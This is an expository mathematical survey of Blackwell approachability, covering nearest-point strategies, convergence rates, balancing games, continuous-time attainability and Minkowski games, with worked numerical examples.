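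Compactness matters when players have infinitely many actions. Suppose the player and the opponent each name a whole number, the player gets 1 if their number is larger and 0 otherwise, and S is the half-line from 1/2 upwards. The response condition holds because, for every q, the player can name a number so large that the opponent rarely matches or exceeds it. But S is not approachable, because an opponent who knows the player's rule can name numbers large enough to win 99 times in 100, and then the long-run average payoff is at most 0.01.

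The condition can also fail for a set that is approachable. Suppose the player names a positive whole number n and receives −1/n whatever the opponent does. No reply gives a payoff of 0 or more, but the player can make the average payoff tend to 0 by naming 1, 2, 3 and so on in successive rounds. Perchet's version for infinite action sets covers this case by requiring only that the payoffs available against each q come arbitrarily close to S. It assumes that the closure of those payoffs is convex and compact, and that the single-number game in each relevant direction has a value.

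The player needs some feedback. In the diagonal game, a player who sees nothing can do no better than repeat one mixed action, which the opponent can defeat by repeating 0 or 1. Seeing the payoff vectors is enough, even if the opponent's actions are hidden. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* defines a strategy as a function of past payoffs alone. Games in which the payoffs are partly hidden need a different theory.

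Requiring the target set to be closed is only a convenience. As Telgarsky points out, a set is approachable exactly when its closure is, because every point is the same distance from both.

### Without the minimax theorem

Linearity allows the minimax theorem to swap the order of the moves in each direction. Telgarsky asks how much of Blackwell's theorem still holds when this swap may fail. The payoffs are bounded but need not be linear in either player's action, and the action sets can be arbitrary.

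The half-space version survives. For a closed convex S it becomes the requirement that, for every direction u and every ε > 0, the player has an action x such that

u·f(x, y) ≤ h(u) + ε for every action y of the opponent.

The condition includes the small allowance ε because a best action may not exist when the action sets are not compact. The player moves first in this condition, as in the definition of approachability, so there is no need to reverse the order of play. The condition is necessary because, if it fails for some u and ε, the opponent can answer every action of the player with one that puts the payoff more than ε outside the half-space, and the average also stays more than ε outside.

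The response version and the dichotomy no longer hold. Suppose both players choose 0 or 1 without randomising. The player's loss is 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match, and the player wants the average loss to be at most 1/2. An opponent who knows the player's rule can make the choices differ every time, so the average loss is 1. A player who knows the opponent's rule can match every time, so the average loss is 0. Neither side therefore has a rule that succeeds against every rule of the other. Telgarsky obtains a similar example from any game with single-number payoffs whose value depends on who moves first, by taking as the target a half-line that ends midway between the two values.

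Telgarsky also proves that a weaker dichotomy holds if the single-number game in every direction has a value and both players have optimal actions. Every set is then either approachable or "avoidable", meaning that the opponent can take the average a fixed distance away from the set infinitely often. This is weaker than excluding the set, which requires the opponent to keep the average away in every round after some point.

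This requirement is strict because it must hold for both u and −u. Minimax theorems commonly assume that the payoff is convex in the action of the player who wants it small and concave in the action of the player who wants it large. If this holds in every direction, each entry of f is both convex and concave in each player's action, so f must be linear in each, apart from an added constant. Sion's theorem has weaker assumptions, and Telgarsky shows that they hold in every direction exactly when u·f is continuous and never switches between rising and falling as one player's action moves along a straight line.

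Randomising can meet the requirement when the original game does not, because expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities. Telgarsky proves that the approachable sets are the same whether we average expected payoffs or randomly drawn ones. In the game of matching choices, the player can toss a fair coin in every round. The expected cost is then 1/2 against any opponent, so the half-line that neither side could secure without randomising becomes approachable.

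## How does Blackwell's strategy choose each move, and how fast does it work?

The half-space condition guarantees a good mixed action for every direction, so the player only has to choose a direction. When the average payoff is outside S, Blackwell's nearest-point strategy uses the direction from the closest point of S to that average.

### The rule

There is no average before the first round, so the player may start with any action. In each later round, the player does the following.

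1. Compute the average payoff x of the rounds so far.
2. Find the point w of S nearest to x. If x is already in S, play any action and go to step 5.
3. Take the difference u = x − w as the direction.
4. Find a mixed action p such that u·f(p, b) ≤ h(u) for every action b of the opponent. Draw an action from p and play it.
5. Add the new payoff vector to the running sum.

Step 4 is a game with single-number payoffs. The player computes u·f(a, b) for every pair of actions and picks the mixed action whose worst expected result is smallest. By the half-space condition, that result is at most h(u). The length of u does not matter, because multiplying u by a positive number multiplies both sides of the inequality by that number. *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* treats this step as a separate procedure called a half-space oracle, which takes a direction and returns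 a suitable action.

Since w is the nearest point to x, no point of S has a larger inner product with u than w has, so h(u) = u·w. Step 4 therefore guarantees that

(x − w)·(f(p, b) − w) ≤ 0 for every b.

This is the choice rule from the game with offered sets, except that p has to work against every b at once.

### Why the average approaches the target

Suppose for now that each round's payoff is the expected payoff v = f(p, b). Let x be the average after t rounds, and let dₜ be its distance from S. The next average is (tx + v)/(t + 1). Its distance from S is at most its distance from w, so

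(t + 1)² dₜ₊₁² ≤ |t(x − w) + (v − w)|² = t² dₜ² + 2t (x − w)·(v − w) + |v − w|².

*Blackwell approachability and regret minimization on simplex domains* (Farina, 2021) gives the following proof. The middle term on the right is at most zero when x is outside S, by step 4, and is zero when x is in S, because then x = w. So t² dₜ² grows by at most |v − w|² in each round.

As in the game with offered sets, the player can ignore any part of S farther than L from the origin, so |v − w| is at most 2L. Adding up T rounds gives T² d_T² ≤ 4L²T, and therefore

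d_T ≤ 2L/√T.

This completes the proof of Blackwell's theorem, since the strategy used only the half-space condition. The bound holds for every sequence of opponent actions, even if the opponent sees p before choosing b. It does not depend on the number of actions or the dimension, and the player does not need to know the game's length in advance. Shimkin (2015), in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*, replaces 2L with a slightly better constant, the largest distance between a possible payoff and a point of S.

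The player can also solve step 4 approximately. If (x − w)·(v − w) is at most ε in every round, the same sum gives d_T² ≤ 4L²/T + ε, so an error of 0.0001 in every round adds at most 0.01 to the distance. Perchet proves a version in which the errors vary from round to round, and the average still converges to S if they shrink to zero.

### A game with a quadrant as its target

Let S be the quadrant of points whose coordinates are both zero or less, and let the payoffs be as follows.

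| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player's first action | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Player's second action | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The first action affects only the second coordinate, and the second action affects only the first.

No fixed mixed action guarantees that the average payoff approaches S. If the player uses the first action with probability p, the expected payoff is (p − 1, p) against left and (1 − p, −p) against right. The opponent can make the second coordinate p by playing left or the first coordinate 1 − p by playing right. At least one of these numbers is 1/2 or more, so the opponent can keep the average at least 1/2 away from S by repeating the action that gives the larger one.

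S is nevertheless approachable, because for every mixed action of the opponent, the player has a reply that puts the expected payoff in S. If the opponent plays left with probability q, the player's first action gives (0, 2q − 1) and the second gives (1 − 2q, 0). At least one of these is in S for every q.

To find the nearest point of S, the player replaces any positive coordinate of the average by 0 and leaves the others alone. The direction u therefore consists of the positive parts of the average: u₁ is the first coordinate if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and likewise for u₂. In these directions h(u) = 0. The inner product of u with the expected payoff is pu₂ − (1 − p)u₁ against left, and the same number with the opposite sign against right. Neither may be positive, so both have to be zero, which gives

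p = u₁/(u₁ + u₂).

So the more the first coordinate exceeds zero, the more often the player uses the first action, which cannot raise it.

Here are five rounds, counting expected payoffs. The player opens with the first action.

| Round | Probability of first action | Opponent | Expected payoff | Running sum | Average | Distance from S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | left | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.00 |
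| 2 | 0 | right | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1/2 | left | (−0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 1.50) | (0.17, 0.50) | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1/4 | right | (0.75, −0.25) | (1.25, 1.25) | (0.31, 0.31) | 0.44 |
| 5 | 1/2 | right | (0.50, −0.50) | (1.75, 0.75) | (0.35, 0.15) | 0.38 |

For example, before round 4 the positive parts are in the ratio 0.5 to 1.5, so the player uses the first action with probability 0.5/2, or 1/4. In round 6 the probability is 1.75/2.5, or 0.7.

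From the second round on, every payoff in the table is perpendicular to the sum of the payoffs before it, as in the game where the opponent offered u and −u. After five rounds the sum's length is about 1.90, whereas it would be 5 if it had grown by a full unit every round.

Every payoff vector in this game has length at most 1, so L = 1. After 10,000 rounds, the average payoff is within 2L/√T = 0.02 of the quadrant, so neither coordinate of the average exceeds 0.02, however the opponent has played.

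### How good is the bound?

The quadrant is a cone, meaning a set that contains every non-negative multiple of each of its points. For such targets the factor 2 is unnecessary. Let R be the running sum and W its nearest point in the cone. The strategy makes (R − W)·v zero or less, so

|R + v − W|² ≤ |R − W|² + |v|².

The squared distance from the running sum to the cone thus grows by at most |v|² each round. *Time-Dependent Blackwell Approachability and Application to Absorbing Games* (2023) gives the resulting bound on the average payoff's distance from the cone, which is the square root of the sum of the squared payoff lengths, divided by T. This bound is at most L/√T, so the guaranteed maximum distance after 10,000 rounds falls from 0.02 to 0.01.

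The player cannot do much better than this. In the quadrant game, let D be the second coordinate of the running sum minus the first. Whatever the player does, D rises by 1 when the opponent plays left and falls by 1 when the opponent plays right. The larger coordinate of the sum is the first coordinate plus the positive part of D, which is D when D is positive and 0 otherwise. If the opponent chooses between left and right by tossing a fair coin every round, the first coordinate has mean zero and the positive part of D has a mean of about 0.4√T. The larger coordinate of the average is therefore at least about 0.4/√T in expectation, or 0.004 after 10,000 rounds. A better strategy could improve the constant but not the 1/√T rate.

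*Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (2024) studies the best possible constant in general. It defines the rate of a game as the smallest total loss that any algorithm can guarantee, divided by √T, in the limit of large T. In the quadrant game, where the loss is T times the distance, the two calculations above show that the rate is between 0.4 and 1.

For some targets, the 1/√T bound can be improved. Shimkin proves that if S is bounded and has a smooth boundary, the nearest-point strategy brings the average expected payoff after T rounds to within a constant times (1 + ln T)/T of S. After 10,000 rounds, (1 + ln T)/T is about 0.001, compared with 0.01 for 1/√T.

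The reason is that the direction turns slowly. For a point x outside S, the distance to S is the largest value of u·x − h(u) over all directions u of length 1, and the direction from w to x attains it. Let u be this direction before a round with payoff v, and u′ the direction afterwards. Then

(t + 1)dₜ₊₁ = t(u′·x − h(u′)) + (u′·v − h(u′)) ≤ t dₜ + (u′·v − h(u′)).

The strategy makes u·v − h(u) zero or less, so any positive part of the last bracket comes from the difference between u′ and u. In round t the average moves by an amount of order 1/t, and its nearest point in S moves no farther. On a smooth boundary, the outward direction turns in proportion to that movement, so the bracket is at most C/t for some constant C. The sum of these bounds, C(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T), grows like ln T. When the average leaves S after a visit, the total restarts at no more than the greatest distance between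 two payoffs, which does not change the order of growth.

For a ball, C is inversely proportional to the radius, so the guarantee is weaker for small balls. The argument fails at the quadrant's corner. If the average is about 1/√t from the corner, a step of size 1/t can turn the direction by about 1/√t, and over T rounds these turns can add up to order √T.

### From expected payoffs to drawn ones

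The analysis so far uses the expected payoff of each round. In an actual game, the player draws an action a from p and receives f(a, b), which can be worse than the expected payoff. There are two ways to handle this difference.

The simpler one is to keep using expected payoffs to choose each move. After each round, a player who has seen b can compute f(p, b) and use the average of these vectors in steps 1 to 3. That average satisfies the bound 2L/√T with certainty. We still have to compare it with the average of the payoffs actually drawn.

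In each round, the drawn payoff minus the expected payoff has mean zero, given everything that happened before the draw. The running total of these errors is therefore a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game where the stakes may depend on the past. The errors largely cancel, so the average drawn payoff is typically within L/√T of the average expected payoff, and the mean distance from the average drawn payoff to S is at most 3L/√T.

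Large deviations are rare. *Blackwell Approachability*, an online exposition that uses this version of the strategy, shows this with Azuma's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large martingale sum by a quantity that falls exponentially in the square of the sum's size. In the quadrant game, the error e is the same in both coordinates and ranges over an interval of length 1, so the chance that luck adds more than 0.02 to the average's coordinates after 10,000 rounds is at most about 1 in 3,000. Otherwise, both coordinates of the drawn average are below 0.03, since the bound for expected payoffs is 0.01.

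For targets with a smooth boundary, drawing actions at random usually cancels the gain in speed. Shimkin notes that the random draws bring the rate back to 1/√T unless every mixed action the player uses puts all its weight on one action.

The martingale argument allows the opponent to see p but requires them to choose b without seeing the drawn action a. If they see a, the average payoff may not approach S. In the quadrant game, an opponent who knows the draw can answer the first action with left and the second with right. Every payoff is then (0, 1) or (1, 0), so the coordinates of the average sum to 1, and the average stays at least about 0.71 from S.

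Blackwell's own version steers by the drawn payoffs, so the player does not have to see the opponent's actions. The squared-distance expansion still works, with v now standing for the drawn payoff. The middle term can be positive in a particular round, but its mean, given the past, is zero or less. Taking means gives

mean of d_T² ≤ 4L²/T,

and the mean distance is again at most 2L/√T.

Even if the mean distance is small at each T, the average could still occasionally move far from S, however late the round. To bound the chance of this, Perchet adds to dₜ² a bound on the total increase that later rounds can contribute. The sum is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is never higher than its current one. A standard inequality due to Joseph Doob limits the chance that such a quantity ever rises far above its starting value, so the chance that the average is more than η from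 S at any time from round n onwards is at most 8L²/(η²n). In the quadrant game, the chance that the average is ever more than 0.1 from S from round 10,000 onwards is at most 8 per cent. Since the bound tends to zero as n grows, the distance tends to zero with probability one.

### What the player has to remember

The strategy uses the past only through the current average payoff and the number of rounds, which the player needs to update the average. If the player instead uses an average of only recent rounds, that average can keep moving away from the target set S. Perchet describes a result of Andriy Zapechelnyuk for the quadrant game when the player uses the average of the last M payoffs. The opponent can drive this moving average into a cycle of four blocks of about M/2 rounds each, with the same pair of actions played in nearly every round of a block. Twice in every cycle, the moving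 average comes close to (−1/2, 1/2) or (1/2, −1/2), both 1/2 away from S. The payoffs of the four blocks cancel, however, so the average over the whole game still converges to the quadrant.

A player with limited memory can run Blackwell's strategy for a block of M rounds, erase the record and start again. Ehud Lehrer and Eilon Solan showed that the overall average then ends up within a distance of order 1/√M of S. Each block's average is that close to S, and because S is convex, the average of the blocks is too.

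Perchet also extends the strategy to weighted averages, which the player uses in place of the ordinary average to choose each move. If round t has weight t, so that recent rounds count most, the bound rises only by a factor of about 1.15.

### Other ways to choose the direction

The vector from the nearest point is only one possible direction. Hart and Mas-Colell (1999), in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies*, let the player use any rule Λ that assigns a direction Λ(x) to each point x outside S. When the average is x, the player chooses a mixed action that keeps the expected payoff in the supporting half-space for Λ(x). They prove that the average approaches S with probability one, against any opponent, if Λ has three properties:

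- Λ(x) changes continuously with x.
- Λ(x) is the gradient of a potential function P, up to a positive factor that varies continuously with x. The gradient is the direction in which P rises fastest, and P must not change faster than some fixed rate.
- Λ(x)·x > h(Λ(x)) for every x outside S, so that a hyperplane at right angles to Λ(x) strictly separates x from S.

Because the conditions involve only the target set S, the same direction rule works in every game where S is approachable, though the mixed action for each direction depends on the game.

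The proof replaces the squared distance with a function Q that is zero on S and positive outside it, with a gradient ∇Q that points the same way as Λ. Round t + 1 moves the average x by (v − x)/(t + 1), which changes Q by about ∇Q(x)·(v − x)/(t + 1). The player's choice keeps the expected value of ∇Q(x)·v at or below h(∇Q(x)), and Hart and Mas-Colell construct Q so that ∇Q(x)·x exceeds h(∇Q(x)) by at least Q(x). In expectation, Q therefore falls by at least 1/(t + 1) of its value, apart from an error that becomes negligible compared with 1/t, and this is enough to drive Q to zero. Without a potential function like Q, the average could circle S without approaching it, even if every step made progress as measured along Λ at that point.

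Blackwell's strategy is the case in which P is the ordinary distance to S. Other measures of distance give other strategies. For an exponent m, one can measure the size of a vector z by adding up the m-th powers of its entries (ignoring signs) and taking the m-th root, and ordinary length is the case m = 2. In the quadrant game, this changes the probability of the first action to

u₁ᵐ⁻¹/(u₁ᵐ⁻¹ + u₂ᵐ⁻¹).

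After the five rounds in the table, where the average is (0.35, 0.15), Blackwell's rule gives 0.7 and the rule with m = 3 gives about 0.84. A larger m puts more weight on the worst coordinate. Every finite m above 1 works for every approachable convex set. *Time-Dependent Blackwell Approachability and Application to Absorbing Games* lets the measure of distance change during play, which can give each coordinate its own rate of convergence. Shimkin and *Refined approachability algorithms and application to regret minimization with global costs* (2020) derive Blackwell's strategy from online optimisation methods.

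Hart and Mas-Colell point out that for a quadrant, the direction is not continuous at the two extremes, m = 1 and m = ∞. This can prevent the average from approaching S, as the quadrant game shows. With m = ∞, the player considers only the larger coordinate of the average, and so always uses a single unmixed action, which the opponent can predict. An opponent who answers the first action with left and the second with right again keeps the average at least 0.71 from S.

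With m = 1, the player gives equal weight to all positive coordinates and none to the others. Suppose the running sum is (0, k), with k positive. Only the second coordinate is positive, so the player uses the second action. The opponent plays right, which moves the sum to (1, k). Both coordinates are now positive, so the player mixes equally. The opponent plays left twice, moving the sum to (0.5, k + 0.5) and then (0, k + 1). Repeating this cycle adds 1 to the second coordinate every three rounds, so the average tends to (0, 1/3) instead of approaching the quadrant.

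## Can the running sum itself be kept inside a fixed set?

A player who brings the average payoff to S may still fail to keep the total within fixed bounds. The stock in a warehouse, for example, is the running sum of deliveries minus orders, and the warehouse can overflow even if the average daily change tends to zero.

If the running sum stays bounded, the average converges to the origin, so a player cannot keep the sum bounded while bringing the average to a closed target that does not contain the origin. Even if the target contains the origin, the sum can grow without bound while the average stays in the target. For example, if S is the disc of radius 1 around the origin and every payoff is (1, 0), the average is in S in every round, but the sum after T rounds is (T, 0). Even if S is the origin alone, an average within L/√T of it allows the sum to grow to L√T.

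In general, if the average after T rounds is at distance r from S, the sum is at distance rT from T·S, the set S scaled by T. For a bounded target with a smooth boundary, Shimkin's faster rate keeps the sum within order ln T of T·S. Perchet and Mannor (2013) show in *Approachability, fast and slow* that a player can approach some sets at the rate 1/T, which keeps the sum within a fixed distance of T·S, although T·S itself usually grows with T.

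Cones are the exception. Magnifying a cone leaves it unchanged, so the sum's distance from the cone is T times the average's distance. Perchet uses this identity to bound the average. Regret is a total of this kind. *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* states Blackwell's dichotomy in terms of totals. The loss that the best algorithm can guarantee grows at most like √T if the target is approachable, and in proportion to T if it is not.

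For some cones, such as the quadrant in the quadrant game, the opponent can force the sum's distance from the cone to grow like √T. The player can prevent this for other cones, such as the line through the diagonal in the diagonal game, where the copying rule keeps the sum within a fixed distance of the line forever.

### Balancing games with finitely many vectors

In the balancing games described earlier, Pusher can make the sum grow like √T if Pusher can choose vectors in every direction. Suppose instead that Pusher must pick each vector v from a finite set V, while Chooser still adds either v or −v to the sum. Chooser wins if the sum stays in a fixed region K forever, and otherwise Pusher wins.

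Bárány (1979), in *On a Class of Balancing Games*, calls a set X V-closed if, for every point x in X and every v in V, at least one of x + v and x − v is also in X. If the starting point lies in a V-closed set inside K, Chooser can keep the running sum in that set forever. Bárány proves that if no such set exists, Pusher has a winning strategy. One of the two players therefore always has a winning strategy, which is not obvious for a game that may never end.

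The proof deletes points from K in stages. The first stage deletes every point x for which some v in V puts both x + v and x − v outside K, because Pusher wins from these points in one round. The second stage applies the same test to the remaining set, which deletes the points from which Pusher wins in two rounds, and later stages continue in the same way. If the starting point is deleted at stage n, Pusher wins within n rounds.

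The points that are never deleted form a V-closed set. If x is such a point and v is in V, then at every stage at least one of x + v and x − v remains, since otherwise x would be deleted next. One of the two must therefore remain at infinitely many stages. Deleted points never return, so that point is never deleted.

For example, let V consist of e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). The four corners of the unit square, {0, 1}², form a V-closed set. The sum stays in this set because Chooser switches the first coordinate between 0 and 1 when Pusher offers e₁, and the second when Pusher offers e₂.

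The same idea works for every finite V. Let P(V) be the set of all sums of subsets of V, including the empty sum, which is the origin. Chooser adds each vector the first time Pusher offers it, subtracts it the second time, and keeps alternating. The running sum then stays in P(V), so its length is at most the sum of the lengths of the vectors in V.

### How small can the region be?

Chooser can also use a shifted copy of P(V), as long as it contains the starting point. Bárány shows that these sets are close to the best possible if no two vectors in V are parallel, because the closed convex hull of any non-empty bounded V-closed set then contains a shifted copy of P(V). Pusher can therefore push the sum at least half the diameter of P(V) away from the origin, where the diameter is the largest distance between two points of the set. Chooser can keep the sum within this distance if the centre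 of P(V) is a sum of vectors in V.

With V = {e₁, e₂}, the centre of P(V) is (1/2, 1/2), which is not such a sum. Half the diameter of P(V) is about 0.71, but Pusher can force the sum to a corner (±1, ±1), about 1.41 from the origin, by offering e₁ and then e₂. If V also contains (1, 1), the centre is (1, 1), which is in P(V). Half the diameter is then 1.41, and Chooser can keep the sum within that distance, so the extra vector doesn't help Pusher.

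Pusher's strategy in the plane resembles the right-angle trick, with a chain of line segments in place of the circle. Pusher rotates the plane so that the diameter of P(V) is horizontal, with length 2h, and reverses vectors where necessary so that none points left. Pusher then lays the non-vertical vectors end to end from (−h, 0), in order of decreasing slope, to form an arch from −h to h. At each turn, Pusher offers the vector that forms the arch at the sum's horizontal position.

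Suppose we raise the arch until it passes through the sum. The offered vector is tangent to the arch, so both of Chooser's options lie on or above it, and the arch's level never falls. To keep the sum in the vertical strip between −h and h, Chooser has to keep reversing direction, and every move to the right followed by a move to the left raises the level by at least some fixed amount. So the sum either leaves the strip or climbs without limit.

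The guarantee for finite V can be weak when V is large. For 100 unit vectors spread evenly over a half-circle, half the diameter of P(V) is about 100/π, or 32, so Pusher can force the sum about that far out. The general bound √T is smaller than 32 for the first thousand rounds. The bound on the sum grows in proportion to the number of vectors, and when V is the full circle there is no bound.

The limit also grows quickly with the dimension. If V consists of all non-zero d-dimensional vectors whose entries are 0 or 1, Bárány finds that the largest absolute value Pusher can force in any entry is exactly 2^(d−2) for d ≥ 2, or 256 in ten dimensions.

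Parallel vectors help Chooser because different vectors can cancel, whereas the switching strategy keeps a separate account for each one. For example, let V = {1, 2, 3, 4} on the number line. P(V) contains the whole numbers from 0 to 10, but those from 0 to 7 already form a V-closed set.

### Regions without a lower limit

Some natural regions are unbounded, and *Balancing games on unbounded sets* (Bárány and Lim, 2025) extends the result about shifted copies of P(V) to them. Suppose no two vectors in V are parallel, X is closed and V-closed, and C is the closed convex hull of X. Let x be an extreme point of C, meaning a point that does not lie inside any segment in C. Then some shifted copy of P(V) lies in C and contains x.

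The condition on x matters because the hull of an unbounded set may have no extreme points. With V = {e₁, e₂}, the whole-number points whose second coordinate minus the first is 0 or 1 form a V-closed set, which lies in a diagonal strip like the one in the diagonal game. No shifted copy of {0, 1}² fits in the strip, since the differences at the corners of a unit square take three values. Chooser can keep the sum in the strip forever, but if Pusher alternates between e₁ and e₂, the sum moves along the strip without bound.

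Bárány and Lim apply the theorem to a problem from the selection test for the 2017 US Mathematical Olympiad team. Pusher may offer any d-dimensional vector whose entries are all 1 or −1, and Chooser must keep every entry of the sum at or below M, with no lower limit. The original problem amounts to showing that Chooser wins if M is greater than 2^(d−1), and online forum users suspected that a much smaller M, polynomial in d, might be enough.

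It is not enough. For odd d, the smallest M with which Chooser wins is 2^(d−2) minus half the number of ways to choose (d − 1)/2 objects from d − 1. For d = 3 this is 1, and for d = 11 it is 512 − 126 = 386. Chooser starts with a copy of P(V) centred on the origin, in which no point has an entry above 2^(d−2), and shifts it down by the same amount in every coordinate, as far as possible while still containing the origin. The formula for even d is similar, with an extra 1/2 when d is a power of 2.

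In this game Chooser wants the sum to stay near the cone of vectors with no positive entries. Each vector has length √d, so the nearest-point rule keeps the sum within √(dT) of this cone. With d = 11, this bound is below 386 for roughly the first 13,500 rounds. An exponentially large fixed limit may therefore be of little use in a game of realistic length.

In *Geometric Give and Take*, Aichholzer, Klost and colleagues (2026) ask instead where Chooser should start. Several lines divide the plane into regions, each with a box of pebbles. In each round, Bob picks a line, and Alice removes one pebble from every box on one side and adds one to every box on the other. Bob wins if a box becomes empty. In balancing-game terms, Bob is Pusher, Alice is Chooser, and K is the set of vectors whose entries are all positive.

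Alice can win by alternating sides on each line. Each box needs one pebble, plus one more for every line whose next use removes a pebble from it. She needs the fewest pebbles if the first use of each line removes them from the side with fewer boxes. The total is then the number of boxes plus, for each line, the number of boxes on its smaller side. Aichholzer and colleagues prove that Bob wins if Alice has one pebble fewer. Two crossing lines make four boxes, with two on each side of each line, so she needs 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 pebbles, arranged as 3, 2, 2 and 1. For n lines in general position, the number grows like n³.

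### Attainability in continuous time

In balancing games, Chooser sees the vector before choosing a sign. *Attainability in Repeated Games with Vector Payoffs* (Bauso, Lehrer and colleagues, 2015) studies the running sum when both players act at once and may use mixed actions. The game runs in continuous time, and while the players use p and q, the sum grows at the expected payoff rate f(p, q), with no randomness. Each player decides in advance when to look at the record and does not react to the opponent between those times.

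A closed set Y is attainable if there is a time t₀ such that, for every ε > 0, the player has a strategy that keeps the running sum within ε of Y at all times after t₀, whatever the opponent does. The same t₀ must work for every ε, though the strategy may depend on ε.

Continuous time removes the √T growth because the player can take smaller and smaller steps. Suppose the origin is approachable, and let the player look at the sum s after intervals of length η, η/2, η/3, …. In each interval the player uses a mixed action p for which s·f(p, q) ≤ 0 for every q. In the k-th interval s moves by at most Lη/k, so its squared length grows by at most L²η²/k². Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, s never gets farther than about 1.28Lη from the origin, and the player can make η as small as desired. The intervals still cover all of time because η(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) grows without bound. In discrete time every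 step has length 1, and the same calculation bounds the squared length by L²T.

Bauso and colleagues prove that a closed convex set Y is attainable exactly when there are a number α > 0 and two approachable sets C and C′ such that

αC + cone(C′) ⊆ Y.

Here αC is C scaled by α, cone(C′) is the set of all non-negative multiples of points of C′, and the left side is the set of all sums of a point of αC and a point of cone(C′). The player first steers towards C for a time α, which brings the running sum close to αC. The player then steers towards C′, which moves the sum only in directions that keep it in Y.

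If Y is an approachable closed convex cone, both C and C′ can be Y, so Y is attainable. The quadrant in the quadrant game is therefore attainable in continuous time, although in discrete time the opponent can make the sum's distance from it grow like √T.

If Y is bounded, cone(C′) must be the origin alone. The condition then requires that the origin be approachable and that δY be approachable for some δ > 0. Approachability of δY lets the player reach Y in time 1/δ, and approachability of the origin lets the player stay there.

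For a single point x, write val(u) for the value of the game with payoff u·f(p, q), which the player wants to be large. The point is attainable exactly when there is a δ > 0 such that, for every direction u,

val(u) ≥ 0 and val(u) ≥ δ u·x.

In the following game, 0 is the only attainable number.

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player's first action | 0 | −1 |
| Player's second action | 1 | 0 |

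The player can stay within any ε of 0 by using the first action when the sum is positive and the second otherwise, with short enough intervals. No other number is attainable, because the opponent can keep the sum from rising by always playing right, or from falling by always playing left. No single strategy makes the sum converge to 0 either, because whatever the player does first, the opponent can create a small error and then prevent the player from undoing it in the same way.

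Every point is attainable exactly when val(u) is positive in every direction. Lehrer, Solan and Bauso show in *Repeated games over networks with vector payoffs* that the player can then make the sum converge to any chosen point with a single strategy. Their example is a distributor who controls the flow of goods into and between two warehouses, while customers decide how much to take out or return. For four of the distributor's actions, whatever the customers do, the changes in stock fall in these ranges.

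| Action | Change in first warehouse | Change in second warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 6 | 2 to 7 |
| 2 | 1 to 6 | −9 to −4 |
| 3 | −8 to −3 | −6 to −1 |
| 4 | −8 to −3 | 5 to 10 |

For any direction u, one of these actions moves each stock in the direction given by the sign of its entry in u, so val(u) is positive. In continuous time the distributor can bring both stocks to any chosen levels. In discrete time the distributor can still keep both stocks bounded by lowering each one when it is above its target and raising it otherwise. The first stock then stays between 8 below and 6 above its target, and the second between 9 below and 10 above.

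A positive margin has the same effect in every discrete-time game if expected payoffs count. Suppose val(u) is at least δ > 0 for every u of length 1. The player can choose p so that s·f(p, q) ≤ −δ|s| for every q, and the new sum satisfies

|s + f(p, q)|² ≤ |s|² − 2δ|s| + L².

The sum gets shorter whenever it is longer than L²/(2δ), so it never exceeds L²/(2δ) + L.

Convergence to a point is harder in discrete time. In an example from Bauso and colleagues, the player contributes −2 or 2 to each payoff and the opponent contributes −1 or 1. The player can keep the sum between −3 and 3, and 0 is attainable in continuous time. In discrete time, an opponent who knows the player's mixed action can add 1 when the player's expected contribution is zero or more and subtract 1 otherwise. Every expected payoff then has an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum cannot converge to 0. Bauso and colleagues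 left open the general condition for attainability in discrete time.

### Minkowski games

Le Roux, Pauly and Raskin (2016), in *Minkowski Games*, return to discrete time and rule out mixing. Each side has a finite list of bounded sets of vectors. In each round, the player names a set from their list and the opponent picks a vector from it. The opponent then names a set from their own list and the player picks a vector from it. Both vectors are added to the running sum.

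In the boundedness version, the player wins if the sum stays in some bounded region, however large. Let the player's sets be A₁, …, Aₙ. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the player wins exactly when, for every choice of one vector aᵢ from each Aᵢ and every set B on the opponent's list,

0 ∈ hull{a₁, …, aₙ} + hull(B).

If the condition fails, the opponent can win by always naming the same B and always answering Aᵢ with the same aᵢ. The sum then moves away at a steady rate, as it did when one offered hull did not contain the origin.

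If the player's list contains only the set {0}, this is the earlier game with offered sets, but with a finite list of them. The player can then keep the sum bounded if and only if the convex hull of every offered set contains the origin. To do so, the player tracks the total s of the vectors picked so far from each set B separately, and keeps −s in d·hull(B), where d is the dimension.

Since hull(B) contains the origin, −s is also in (d + 1)·hull(B). Dividing −s by d + 1 gives a weighted average of vectors in B, and by Carathéodory's theorem, d + 1 of them are enough. At least one of these, v, has a weight of 1/(d + 1) or more, which becomes at least 1 after multiplying by d + 1 again. The player can therefore pick v, and subtracting one copy of it from −s leaves −(s + v), which is in d·hull(B). Each account therefore never exceeds dL in length, and with m sets the whole sum never exceeds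 mdL. With ten sets in the plane, the limit is 20L, which L√T reaches after 400 rounds.

In the opposite special case, the opponent's list contains only {0}, so the player chooses an action and the opponent chooses the result. The player wins if every selection a₁, …, aₙ has the origin in its convex hull. Equivalently, for every direction u there is an action whose possible results all satisfy u·a ≤ 0. This is Blackwell's half-space condition for the origin, restricted to pure actions.

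The player keeps track of the opponent's latest answer xᵢ to each action and writes the sum as α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ, with weights between 0 and 1 and at least one weight equal to 0. The player uses an action with weight 0, and the opponent's new answer enters with weight 1. If all weights are now positive, the player takes a weighted average of the xᵢ that equals zero and subtracts a multiple of it just large enough to reduce one weight to 0, which leaves the sum unchanged. Since at most n − 1 weights are positive, the sum never exceeds (n − 1)L in length.

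### How hard is it to find the winner?

The condition for boundedness involves every possible selection of vectors, and there can be exponentially many. Le Roux and colleagues show that deciding the winner is coNP-complete when the sets are polytopes with rational corners, even if the opponent's list contains only {0}. Membership in coNP means that if the player cannot keep the sum bounded, there is a short proof, here a losing selection, that a computer can check quickly. Completeness means the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in coNP.

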